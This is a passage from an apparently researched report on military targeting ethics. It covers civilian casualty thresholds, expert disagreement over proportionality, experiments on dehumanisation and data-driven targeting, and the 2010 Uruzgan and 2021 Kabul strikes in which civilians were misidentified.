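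| Strikes | Expected deaths per strike | Total expected | Actual deaths per strike | Total actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 8 | 320 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 20 | 800 |
| 20 | 11 | 220 | 44 | 880 |
| **100** | **5 on average** | **500** | **20 on average** | **2,000** |

Even if every estimate is right, 500 civilians die without the commander ever having to call a superior. If better software lets the staff find twice as many similar targets, the total rises to 1,000 and there is still no breach.

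The law doesn't require anyone to test that total either. As EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains, the proportionality rule applies to a specific attack. It is unclear exactly what counts as one "attack", but *Reflections on "Incidental Harm"* (2018) reports agreement that the right unit is neither a single strike nor a whole military campaign. Lawyers might therefore assess several strikes on one compound together, but probably not all hundred. The 500 deaths might also be lawful, since the military gains add up too. It is still sensible to ask whether the campaign is worth 500 lives, but the threshold gives nobody a reason to do so.

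With the wrong occupancy figure, 60 of the 100 strikes kill more than 15 people. The files still list 500 expected deaths and no breach, and the error will go unnoticed unless someone counts the dead and compares the result with the forecast. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had relied on old census data. He also said the military stopped ground investigations in 2015 and never checked its forecasts against actual deaths.

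### Do numbers displace judgement?

Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that the whole practice pushes commanders away from what the law requires. Dorsey treats proportionality as a last safeguard. Attackers must first take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to avoid harming them, and only then ask whether the remaining harm is excessive. A staff that starts from an allowance of 15 civilian deaths may never ask whether it could attack the same target without killing any civilians.

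The legal test also depends on what a reasonable commander, acting in good faith, would decide in the particular case. Dorsey thinks no formula can reproduce that judgement, and that trying to do so repeats a mistake the US military made in Vietnam. There it scored the progress of "pacification" with a computerised survey, the Hamlet Evaluation System, whose subjective and manipulated inputs hid what was happening in the villages. Critics named this kind of mistake after Robert McNamara, then defense secretary. Decision-makers who make it focus on what they can measure and come to treat everything else as unimportant.

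Dorsey argues that once commanders have seen a figure, they anchor their later judgements to it, even when new information should change their minds. A threshold can also make deaths below it feel routine. If commanders often approve strikes just under the limit, they may come to accept more deaths and demand less evidence about the next target. Dorsey expects AI decision-support systems to make this worse by producing figures faster, making them seem objective and not showing which alternatives were left out.

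Dorsey argues about risks and does not measure whether commanders who see numbers make worse decisions than those who don't. The argument is also not a case for abandoning numbers, since militaries could hardly carry out Dorsey's proposals without estimates. Dorsey wants them to record the same kinds of harm before and after each strike so that they can correct their forecasts, and wants officers to train by comparing past cases. The objection is strongest against using a number to end discussion, which, if Gersten is right, is what Central Command wanted when it first set the numbers.

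Defenders of thresholds reply that commanders without a number may not discuss acceptable harm at all. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called the threshold a "forcing mechanism" for deciding what harm is acceptable before a campaign begins. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, thought it especially useful in air wars, where the people who order strikes never meet the population. He said there was strong evidence that lower thresholds led to fewer civilian deaths. Lower thresholds probably do reduce deaths, but militaries tend to raise them when they expect harder fighting, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

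Gersten's experience suggests that requiring a superior's approval can be a weak check. When he needed to exceed his limit in the war against Islamic State, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian deaths. Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". Having to call Austin may have deterred weaker requests, but his approval added little scrutiny if he never refused.

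Recorded estimates also let investigators compare a forecast of, say, four deaths with the number of people killed, which they cannot do with a commander's unspoken sense of proportion. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to isolate how well a particular estimation tool reduced casualties. Larry Lewis, who had co-written a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, and said that predicted and actual harm differed enough to make such statistics necessary. Better calibration could also help the attacker. Another Defense Daily report pointed out that if estimates are systematically too high, commanders are holding back for no good reason.

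The records are useful only if somebody checks them, and the United States has recently reduced the staff who would do so. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reported that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's civilian harm programme in 2025 and lowered the level of command that could authorise lethal force. In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) added that the Pentagon had scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

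The Pentagon still publishes an annual count of civilian deaths. For 2025 it acknowledged 153, all from three strikes in Yemen, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The Pentagon had visited no sites and interviewed nobody, and it was still assessing 15 other incidents. Airwars put the toll of the same campaign at 258 or more. Given that gap, an auditor could not tell whether the original forecasts were accurate.

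### How far do experts agree?

If planners are to rely on judgement instead of a number, it matters whether two competent people would judge the same attack alike. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested this in *Unreliable protection* (2020) with 289 academic experts on the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public.

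Each participant read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small airbase. Those who accepted that a target was legitimate then chose one of four answers: allow the attack only if it put no civilian at risk, allow it almost regardless of how many lives were lost, name a maximum number of civilian deaths, or decline to give a reasoned answer. The researchers also varied details that should have made no difference, such as the order of the two targets and whether participants had first seen an arbitrary number.

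Expertise helped in some ways. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy*, which summarises the results, reports that academics and officers were less likely than the public to choose "zero" or "any number". They also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, as the rule implies they should, while the public gave nearly the same answers for both.

It did not bring the experts' numbers together. These are the limits that they set for the headquarters:

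| | Median limit | Gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles | Gap divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 125 deaths | 450 deaths | 3.6 |
| Military officers | 50 deaths | 183 deaths | 3.7 |

The officers' limits varied less in absolute terms, but only because they were lower. Relative to each group's median, the two groups were equally divided. Even the 40th and 60th percentiles of the academics' limits were 100 deaths apart. Most of the officers who named a number would have rejected an attack expected to kill 100 civilians, while most of the academics who named one would have accepted it. The public's limits for the headquarters varied less than the experts', mainly because the public did not raise its limits for the more valuable target.

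American academics and officers were more permissive about civilian deaths than their non-American counterparts and agreed less with one another. Statman told CFHU, a Canadian organisation that supports the Hebrew University, that Israeli officers were "far less tolerant" of civilian deaths than their international counterparts. The only other officers in the sample were American, and answers to a questionnaire do not show what an army does in war.

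The results on bias complicate Dorsey's case. Academics were as easily swayed by irrelevant details as the public, but the researchers found no significant biases among the officers, the people most likely to work with real thresholds. The 234 officers were divided among several versions of the survey, so the study could have missed a modest effect. An irrelevant number in a survey is also a much weaker anchor than a limit issued by headquarters.

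The design probably exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. Participants had only two short descriptions, without an intelligence file, colleagues or a legal adviser, and they had to imagine how much the headquarters mattered. Officers who train together on detailed cases might set limits closer together. Still, a quarter of the academics set limits at least 450 deaths higher than another quarter did, and it would take much more information to close that gap.

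An earlier experiment suggests that some of the disagreement comes from politics. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016) gave 331 practising lawyers and legal academics one of 16 versions of a plan for a targeted killing, which combined four levels of importance for the goal with four levels of harm to rights. As the doctrine requires, participants were more likely to judge a plan proportionate when the goal was more important and the harm smaller. But their politics also predicted their answers. Hawks judged the plan proportionate 91% of the time, centrists 78% and doves 52%. Changes in the facts shifted hawks' and doves' answers by similar amounts, so the two groups seem to have reasoned in much the same way from different starting points.

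Professional experience may protect people from some errors. Sarel (2025), in *Framing Effects in Proportionality Analysis*, found that framing barely affected how administrative judges assessed constitutional cases. However, proportionality in constitutional law differs from proportionality in military targeting, and two judges who are unaffected by framing can still reach opposite verdicts.

Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the team had hoped experts would reveal how many deaths a given military gain could justify, "but they couldn't". Three of the researchers returned to the problem in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022). They doubt that experts can offer practical guidance on such cases and turn to virtue ethics, which judges an action by the character it expresses. Because experts do not agree on a number, Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute thinks applying the principle of proportionality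 should focus on the steps a military takes before it decides to attack and on how it investigates civilian harm afterwards.

A threshold would at least make officers in the same campaign treat similar strikes alike, which they apparently would not do if they relied on their own judgement. But the experiments give no reason to expect two headquarters to choose the same threshold. The US military lowered its threshold from 30 to zero for most targets within about a decade, although the law did not change.

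## Does dehumanising people, in words or as data, make killing easier?

Two officers can read the same forecast of four civilian deaths and give those deaths different weight, depending on how they see the people who would die. Since the 1970s psychologists have argued that dehumanisation, or regarding people as less than fully human, makes killing them easier. Experiments support part of this idea, but they also suggest that people sometimes want to hurt a victim because they see him as human. Almost all the participants were members of the public who had never chosen a target.

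### The hypothesis

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist, set out in a 1973 article on massacres that soldiers and officials commit under orders the hypothesis that dehumanising people makes killing them easier. He assumed that most people have strong inhibitions against killing because they see the other person as an individual with a life of his own and as a member of the same human community. In Kelman's account, the inhibitions weaken if they stop seeing him in these ways, but they still need a reason to kill, such as an order or the prospect of taking the victim's land.

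In a 1975 experiment, Albert Bandura and two colleagues asked students to supervise groups of decision-makers and punish bad decisions with electric shocks, choosing the strength themselves. (Nobody received a shock.) Students who overheard a remark that the group was a "rotten, animalistic bunch" chose stronger shocks than those who heard a neutral description. But Landry, Ghezae and colleagues point out in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (2025) that the remark presumably also made the students dislike the group. The experiment cannot separate the effect of dehumanisation from the effect of dislike, and much of the later argument is about how to do that.

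Researchers usually distinguish animalistic dehumanisation, which likens people to animals and denies that they have self-control or reason, from mechanistic dehumanisation, which treats them as objects, machines or data. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, calls the animalistic form "hot", because it works through contempt, disgust or hatred, and the mechanistic form "cold", because it produces indifference. An analyst who calls the men in a compound "rats" is engaging in the animalistic form, while one who thinks of them only as tracks 14 to 19 on a screen is engaging in the mechanistic form. Worries about AI mostly concern the mechanistic form, but Landry and colleagues note that most research on explicit dehumanisation has measured the animalistic one.

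### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

People can harm someone for gain without wanting him to suffer, as when a shopper buys a cheap shirt made in a sweatshop. They can also harm someone because they think he deserves it. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) predicted that dehumanisation would make it easier to harm people for gain but would not increase harm meant as punishment. They reasoned that someone who wants revenge wants a victim who can feel pain and understand why it is happening.

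They tested this in five online experiments with Americans. They measured dehumanisation by asking participants how capable the victims were of planning, feeling pain and experiencing emotions such as love and hatred. In the first two experiments, they measured the correlation (r) between these ratings and approval of harm. A negative correlation means that people who saw less humanity in the victims tended to approve more of harming them.

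| What participants did | People | Harm for gain | Harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated their approval of harmful practices | 187 | r = −0.39 for sweatshops and animal experiments | r = −0.01 for executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers |
| Rated their approval of drone strikes | 101 | r = −0.34 for strikes that kill Iraqi civilians | r = 0.11 for strikes that kill terrorists (not significant) |
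| Rated their willingness to break a stranger's thumb, from 1 to 7 | 363 | 4.64 if he was just "a man", 3.90 if he had a name and a personality | 4.04 and 4.13 (no significant difference) |
| Rated a stranger's humanity, from 1 to 5 | 352 | 3.91 after imagining harming him, 4.46 otherwise | 3.98 and 3.78 (not quite significant) |
| Did the same for a sleeping stranger | 362 | 2.99 and 2.85 (no significant difference) | 3.60 and 2.98 |

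The drone experiment comes closest to targeting. One group read about strikes that caused collateral damage to innocent Iraqi civilians, and the other about strikes that killed Islamic State terrorists. In a separate pilot study, 96 people saw the civilian deaths mainly as harm done for another purpose and the terrorists' deaths mainly as deserved. Participants who thought Iraqi civilians had less capacity for pain or love approved more of strikes that killed them, but those who saw terrorists as less human did not approve more of strikes that killed terrorists. Each group had only about fifty people, and perceived humanity accounted for about 12% of the variation in approval of the strikes that killed civilians. The experiment measured attitudes people already held, so it does not show that dehumanisation caused the approval.

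The thumb experiment does test cause and effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions that participants read. In the harm-for-gain version, participants imagined receiving $2 million for breaking a stranger's thumb. In the punishment version, the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Leaving out his name and personality made participants more willing to hurt him for money but had no detectable effect on their willingness to punish him. The theory predicts this difference between the two results, but the difference was only marginally significant (P = 0.086). The impersonal description also called him "a man", which is not an insult. The experiment tested the effect of knowing nothing personal about a victim, so it is more relevant to target files than to propaganda.

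One of the results has since been replicated in a much larger sample. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated one result from each of 26 papers. For the paper by Rai and colleagues, they used 855 participants, compared with 182 in the original. FORRT's *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as successful. This counts in the paper's favour, since only 14 of the 26 results replicated. But Holzmeister and colleagues warn that replicating one result does not show that the others in the same paper are reliable. Judging by the size of the original sample, they probably repeated the money half of the thumb experiment. They cannot have repeated the drone experiment, which had only 101 participants.

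If Rai and colleagues are right, dehumanisation matters more for the bystanders of a strike than for its target. A commander may want a bomb-maker dead because he holds the man responsible for a massacre, and he can want this while still seeing him as fully human. He doesn't want the family next door dead, but seeing them as less than fully human would make it easier to accept their deaths in order to kill the bomb-maker, and so might distort his judgement of proportionality.

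### Hatred of people seen as human

Critics including Paul Bloom, Johannes Lang, Kate Manne and Harriet Over doubt that dehumanisation explains much violence. Perpetrators who call their victims vermin often go on to humiliate them, put them on trial or force them to watch one another suffer, which would make little sense if they really saw them as vermin. On this view, "vermin" works as an insult because both sides know the victim is a person who would hate to be called that. Perpetrators also call their victims traitors and criminals, which only humans can be. And when people use animal slurs, they tend to attribute human faults, such as arrogance and corruption, to the group.

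Manne's example is Elliot Rodger, who carried out a mass shooting in Isla Vista, California, in 2014. He said he was punishing women for preferring other men. He was enraged because he knew they could think, love and choose. If the critics are right, psychologists who thought they were measuring dehumanisation were largely measuring intense dislike.

Defenders reply that people can recognise some human capacities in a group and still see its members as less than fully human. Committed Nazis accepted that Jews were biologically human but denied that Jews had the moral qualities of true human beings. Dehumanisation can also occur without dislike. Some European colonists may have felt warmly towards indigenous peoples while believing that these peoples lacked rational souls.

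Landry and colleagues combined 120 existing studies covering 128,022 people. Support for violence had a correlation of 0.35 with dehumanisation and 0.16 with dislike. Dehumanisation and dislike were also correlated with each other (0.40), so the researchers put both into one model to separate their effects. Dehumanisation still predicted support for violence when dislike was held constant, with a standardised effect of 0.30, but the effect of dislike with dehumanisation held constant was only 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

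This first comparison was not a fair test of dislike. In 63% of the measurements, researchers had recorded only general coldness towards a group, for example on a "feeling thermometer". Coldness correlates weakly with support for violence (0.09), whereas intense emotions such as anger (0.25) and prejudiced attitudes (0.33) correlate more strongly. The critics' theory is about hatred, so measuring coldness does not test it. Another limitation is that nearly all the data came from the United States, Britain and Germany.

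Landry and colleagues therefore surveyed 3,773 people in seven samples, most connected with a current conflict. They asked whether people felt contempt, anger, disgust or hatred towards the other group, and whether they thought it was immoral or stupid. To measure dehumanisation, they used statements such as "[target] don't seem truly human" and the "Ascent of Man" scale. On this scale, people rate how human a group is from 0 to 100, using a picture of an ape-like ancestor gradually becoming an upright person. To measure support for violence, they asked whether people agreed with acts such as executing prisoners or killing the whole group, but they asked Hindus and Muslims in India only about killing each other's extremists.

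| Who answered | About whom | People | Correlation between dehumanisation and support for violence | Effect after allowing for dislike and other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and paedophiles | 396 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Russians | Ukrainians | 548 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Ukrainians | Russians | 534 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | 900 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
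| Palestinians | Israelis | 426 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Indian Hindus | Muslims | 484 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Indian Muslims | Hindus | 485 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The effect shrank in every sample once the researchers allowed for dislike, but it never disappeared. The critics were therefore right that dehumanisation and dislike had been mixed together. When Landry and colleagues compared dehumanisation with each form of dislike and each personality trait in turn, dehumanisation was the stronger predictor in 69% of the comparisons, and the rest showed no significant difference.

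They also asked 1,180 people who had rated a group at 70 or below whether they meant it literally. Of these, 59% said the group was in some sense truly less than human, and 41% said they were expressing some other attitude. Among people with the same rating and level of dislike, those who meant it literally scored 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale of support for violence. The critics' account therefore fits a large minority of the people who use such language.

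Finally, the researchers ran an experiment with 753 Americans. About half read an article and watched testimony in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse for invading Ukraine and described disobeying orders, while the others saw nothing. Those who saw the material dehumanised Russian soldiers less and disliked them less, and their support for Ukrainian war crimes against the soldiers was 0.59 points lower on the seven-point scale. The team then estimated how much each change in attitude contributed to the total standardised effect on support for war crimes (−0.33). Dehumanisation accounted for −0.24, intense negative emotions for about −0.09 and judgements of stupidity for about −0.03. Reduced coldness had a slight opposite effect when the other attitudes were held constant.

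The random assignment shows that the material reduced support for war crimes. As Landry and colleagues acknowledge, it does not prove that reduced dehumanisation was the reason, because they measured all the attitudes in one sitting and the same article and video changed every one of them. Still, their results and the surveys together make it hard to argue that dehumanisation is simply dislike.

They also seem to contradict Rai and colleagues, since executing a captured invader is plainly meant as punishment. Much of the conflict comes from how each team defined dehumanisation. Rai and colleagues asked whether victims could think and feel, but someone can believe that a paedophile feels pain and still consider him subhuman. Other psychologists had already complained that this narrow definition missed such cases. Valdesolo, Graham and Rai replied in *Reply to Fincher et al* that the definition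 was deliberately narrow, and noted that their critics accepted the finding that seeing less of a mind in victims makes people apathetic towards them. There may therefore be two separate dangers: overlooking a victim's mind makes it easier to sacrifice him, and believing that he is subhuman goes with wanting him dead.

### Officials' words about Gaza

On 9 October 2023, two days after a Hamas-led attack killed more than 1,100 people in Israel, the Israeli defence minister, Yoav Gallant, announced a complete siege of Gaza. He said Israel was fighting "human animals" and would act accordingly. The next day he repeated the phrase to troops near the border and told them he had "released all restraints". Ghassan Alian, the general who heads the military body controlling the flow of goods into Gaza, also used "human animals" in a video message to Gaza's residents.

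Gallant's defenders say he meant Hamas, and in his speech to the troops he then immediately compared the enemy to Islamic State. That defence is harder to make for Alian, who was addressing civilians and accused them of celebrating the attack. Even if a speaker means only fighters, a soldier who cannot tell fighters from civilians may apply the phrase to everyone.

South Africa relied on such statements in the case it brought against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, in whole or in part, and South Africa argued that the officials had declared that intent. It also showed the judges footage of soldiers chanting that there were no "uninvolved" people in Gaza, as evidence that the message had reached the troops. Israel's lawyers answered that these were selected remarks, some made in anguish, and that its policy was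 set out in war cabinet decisions and in orders to spare civilians.

The court quoted Gallant, President Isaac Herzog and another minister in its order of 26 January 2024. It found that at least some of the rights South Africa asserted for Palestinians were plausible. It ordered Israel, by sixteen votes to one, to prevent and punish direct and public incitement to genocide. It did not decide whether Israel had committed genocide.

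South Africa used the words as evidence of what the speakers intended. Kelman's hypothesis is about how words affect listeners, which needs different evidence. A minister's remark might reveal his intentions without changing how pilots behave. Experiments give some reason to expect an effect on the public. *Human or not* reports that dehumanising language made people's foreign-policy attitudes more hawkish. Contrary to its author's expectations, the language did not make them angrier or more disgusted.

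Many Israelis already held such views, or soon came to. In the survey that Landry and colleagues ran in Israel in November 2023, 38% of respondents rated Palestinians at 70 or below. A little over half of those, about a fifth of the whole sample, said they meant it literally. Palestinian respondents did not get this follow-up question because of a programming error. An earlier study, *The Enemy as Animal*, measured open dehumanisation among 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war and found it on both sides. The weaker side in a war can evidently dehumanise the stronger one too, though it has fewer opportunities to act on this through air strikes.

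Gallant's words are fairly easy to link to the siege, because he had the authority to order it and announced it in the same speech. Linking them to a particular air strike would require much more evidence. An investigator would have to know who approved the strike and whether those people had heard or used such language, perhaps from chat logs or recordings. The investigator would also need signs that the language affected the decision, for instance that an officer accepted a weak identification or left a family out of the casualty estimate.

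Deaths can also rise because commanders raise the casualty threshold, intelligence gets worse or staff have less time for each target. To separate these explanations from the effect of dehumanising language, researchers could compare similar strikes by units whose commanders did and did not talk this way. They could also compare one unit's decisions before and after a speech, provided that its rules stayed the same. In Gaza the rules reportedly changed, as a later section explains. Gallant's remark about restraints could itself have worked as an instruction. If officers loosened their rules because the minister told them to, more civilians would die even if no officer's opinion of Palestinians had changed.

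Dehumanising language may also follow violence. In their fourth experiment, Rai and colleagues found that participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 rated him as less human than participants who did not. An officer who has approved two hundred strikes may begin to talk about "animals" because it makes the work easier to live with. His language would then be a result of the killing, and stopping him from using it might not save anyone.

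### People as data

People can treat a target as less than a person without insulting him. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants to ban autonomous weapons, warned in 2024 that machines reduce people to "data points". This could mean that reducing people to data wrongs them, which is a moral claim, or that it makes others more willing to kill them, which is a psychological claim and the only one of the two that evidence can test.

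The best-known version of the moral argument appeals to human dignity. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made this argument about autonomous weapons in the 2010s. He argued that taking a life is so grave that a human who understands what death means ought to deliberate first. A machine cannot understand this, so when it selects and kills someone, nobody has considered whether that particular person should die. The wrong lies in how the decision was made, so it would remain even if the target was lawful and the weapon hit nobody else.

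An AI decision-support system formally leaves the decision to a person, so Heyns's objection does not apply to it directly, but it does apply if that person approves a score without thinking about the man it refers to. An officer who approves forty recommendations in an hour has probably not deliberated, unlike one who spends that hour on a single file. The dignity argument therefore depends in practice on how officers review recommendations, which the next two sections examine.

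In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons encourage people to place less moral value on those they target, and also weaken the moral agency of those who do the killing. They draw on the terrible history of methodical, unemotional killing to answer supporters of these weapons, who often promise that machines will kill precisely and without emotion. A system has to fit people into categories before it can process them. Those who run it can come to feel that they are managing a procedure, and because each step looks technical, nobody experiences a moment of choosing to kill.

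The most common reply to the dignity argument is that war was anonymous long before computers. A gunner in 1916 fired at map coordinates and never learned who was in the trench. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim as an individual, it rules out most artillery, and few who make the argument want to go that far. They can answer that the gunner's commander at least decided to attack that trench on that day, but this standard only requires a human decision about the attack as a whole, which some uses of AI would also meet. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist sympathetic to the campaign, advised it in 2019 not to rely on dignity alone because the concept has so many meanings.

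A second reply is that emotion also leads soldiers to kill civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has long argued that a machine will not shoot out of fear or take revenge for a dead friend. Work by Rai and colleagues gives this some support, since it suggests that people punish victims whom they see as fully human. An unemotional system would have no desire to punish, but Renic and Schwarz argue that it would also have no reluctance to kill. Soldiers' reluctance has sometimes saved people whom the rules would have allowed them to kill. Which of these effects matters more in a given war is an empirical question.

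The victims' own interests also matter. If an automated system would kill 50 bystanders in a campaign where human analysts would kill 100, most of the people at risk would presumably choose the system, whatever it did to their dignity. A defender of Heyns could say that some wrongs are worth avoiding even if more people die, but it is harder to say this on behalf of the 50 additional people who would die.

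### What experiments show about data and distance

The psychological claim has much less evidence than its supporters' confidence suggests. In November 2025 Lushenko wrote that nobody had tested whether drones and autonomous weapons raise public support for force by dehumanising their targets. He and his co-authors had recently studied the question with representative samples of Americans and Israelis. They varied whether participants read about the targets or saw pictures of them, and whether an operator or a machine made the decision. Lushenko expected mechanistic dehumanisation through images to affect support more than animalistic dehumanisation through words.

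The results do not seem to be public yet. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies* (2026), an abstract for a British International Studies Association conference, appears to describe the American half of the study. In June 2026 it still said that the claim "has yet to be empirically tested".

In two earlier surveys, Lushenko and his colleagues varied the skin colour, location, sex and role of people targeted in US drone strikes. These variations did little to raise support, which was highest in both surveys among participants who received none of these details. He takes this to mean that people may be readier to approve of killing someone they know little about. The thumb experiment also hints at this, since participants were more willing to hurt "a man" for money than an insecure, imaginative man called John.

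If that is right, the content of the data matters most. For example, one invented entry for a target reads "male, 0.87, building 212". Another for the same target adds that he runs a pharmacy, that seven people sleep in the building, and that an analyst doubts the phone number is his. Both are data, but an officer is more likely to hesitate over the second. Some of the added details also matter legally, especially the seven people and the doubtful phone number. Software could leave such details out to save time, but digital records don't require this, and a designer could instead put them at the top of the screen.

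Surveys show that people are uneasy about machines that kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Among lethal uses, support was highest for systems that only advise, lower for systems with a human in the loop and lowest for fully autonomous ones, though average support for these fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain. The unease may have little to do with dehumanisation. Respondents might expect the machine to malfunction, or worry that no one would be held responsible for its mistakes.

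### The missing evidence on targeting staff

Nearly all of this research measures what members of the public say they would support. Landry and colleagues call this a key limitation of their own study, because attitudes do not always predict behaviour. Targeting staff also differ from the public in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. Officers have legal training, and colleagues and superiors who may ask questions, which should limit the influence of a label. But they also see targets every day, often only as images and coordinates, and may have stopped noticing what this information leaves out.

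The closest evidence concerns how fighters see themselves. *A Survey of Military Combatants to Establish Self-Dehumanization's Construct Validity*, a preprint based on 503 Ukrainians who had used lethal force, found that those who experienced themselves as emotionless instruments were more focused on killing and more likely to want to commit war crimes. Those who felt like animals were both drawn to violence and distressed by it. A related preprint, *Eerily Just Validating*, draws on interviews with American and Ukrainian soldiers and argues that military institutions help to produce this sense of being an instrument. Renic and Schwarz fear something similar for people who operate automated systems. But the survey's respondents were fighting a war of survival, and some may have been describing how they coped. The survey also measured their desires rather than their actions.

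A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give serving officers the same strike file and vary only whether it describes the people in it as named individuals, as "military-aged males" or as numbered tracks with a score. They could record whether the officers approved the strike, asked for more vetting or accepted more civilian deaths. Statman and colleagues have already got 234 officers to state how many civilian deaths would be acceptable, but did not vary the description of the victims. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that describing people by labels or as data makes targeting staff more willing to kill remains a reasonable inference from studies of other people.

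## How do human reviewers come to mistake civilians for targets?

Few experiments have studied targeting staff, but investigators have sometimes reconstructed what staff saw and said before a strike that went wrong. The fullest public record concerns an American attack in Afghanistan in 2010. The people involved watched a civilian convoy for more than four hours and still mistook it for a Taliban force. The military's investigation listed only human and organisational failings, so the case shows that human review can fail badly even when automation does not contribute to the error.

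### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, two SUVs and a pickup truck carrying more than 30 civilians were driving down a mountain road in Uruzgan province. About a dozen US special operations soldiers had landed a few miles away to look for insurgents (The Week, *Anatomy of a tragic error*). A Predator drone crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida and the crew of an AC-130 gunship were all following the convoy for the soldiers on the ground. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the military's record of the radio traffic and cockpit talk.

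In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory traces how the drone crew's language changed. Through the infrared camera, the passengers seemed to have a cold spot on their chests. The pilot said that Afghans wrapped things in their clothes so that crews could not identify them. The crew had seen no weapons, which the pilot took to mean that the men were hiding some. The crew had been calling them "individuals", "passengers" and "guys", but now began to call them "MAMs", for military-aged males.

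At about 6:15 a.m. the convoy stopped and the passengers got out to pray. Afghan civilians also pray at dawn, but the drone's camera operator concluded, "This is definitely it. This is their force," according to the extract in *Baby Boomers* (Harper's Magazine, 2017). When a colleague pointed out an adolescent near one of the SUVs, the operator replied that teenagers could fight.

The screeners in Florida were more doubtful. Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) quotes the exchange at 7:38 a.m., when the pilot passed their count to the soldiers, who could not see the convoy. The screeners had counted 21 military-aged males, no women and "two possible children". When the soldiers asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers, the camera operator said they were more like adolescents or teens, and the pilot settled on "early teens". Nobody had new evidence about the two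 children, but within a few sentences the crew had placed them in an age group it already considered old enough to fight. Their age should not have mattered anyway, because an unarmed teenager is as much a civilian as a toddler.

Helicopters then fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles. The official investigation put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Swanson, writing for the anti-war group World Beyond War, notes that survivors also counted 23 dead, while the military elsewhere acknowledged 15 or 16.

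Several people could have prevented the attack or cut it short:

| Who | What they had to go on | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ground force commander | Radio reports, with no view of the convoy | Ordered the strike, believing that insurgents were trying to outflank him |
| Drone crew | Live video and the screeners' messages | Reported inaccurately and played down signs that the convoy was harmless |
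| Screeners | The same video | Reported possible children, but the pilot relayed the report |
| Command posts | Reports from the drone crew, the soldiers and intelligence staff | Did not analyse the reports properly or warn the commander |
| Helicopter crew | Their own view of the vehicles | Opened fire, then stopped on seeing brightly coloured clothes |

The entries on the commander, the drone crew and the command posts follow U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The detail that the clothes suggested women and children comes from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force, reprimanded four officers, admonished two junior officers and asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. The crew is notorious because its conversation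 was recorded in the transcript, although it neither ordered the strike nor fired.

The investigation attributed the deaths to poor training, communication and judgement. Holder (2022) argues in *Compliance Trap*, a report for the campaign group Article 36, that those involved had already decided they wanted a strike and then worked to make it justifiable under the rules. The rules required them to identify weapons and military-aged males, so they looked for both. The transcript partly supports this. One crew member hoped that headquarters might "let us have one vehicle" because they had tracked the convoy for so long. But people who sincerely fear an attack would also search for weapons, and a transcript cannot show which motive was stronger. The motive matters for prevention because better video will help less if a crew mainly wants permission to fire.

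### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists seven children among the dead, the youngest aged two. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and the military expected another attack.

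The strike cell, a remote operations centre in Qatar, had plenty of information. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, said in a briefing broadcast by CNN (2021) that in 36 hours his staff received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats, some of which conflicted. They also had reports that the Afghan branch of Islamic State was using a particular compound. Air & Space Forces Magazine summarises the findings of the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said. He thought the initial interest in Ahmadi's white Toyota Corolla was reasonable because the car had gone to places that matched the intelligence. The cell followed the car for eight hours. During that time somebody handed over a computer bag, which looked like confirmation to analysts who already suspected Ahmadi, because the airport bomber had used one.

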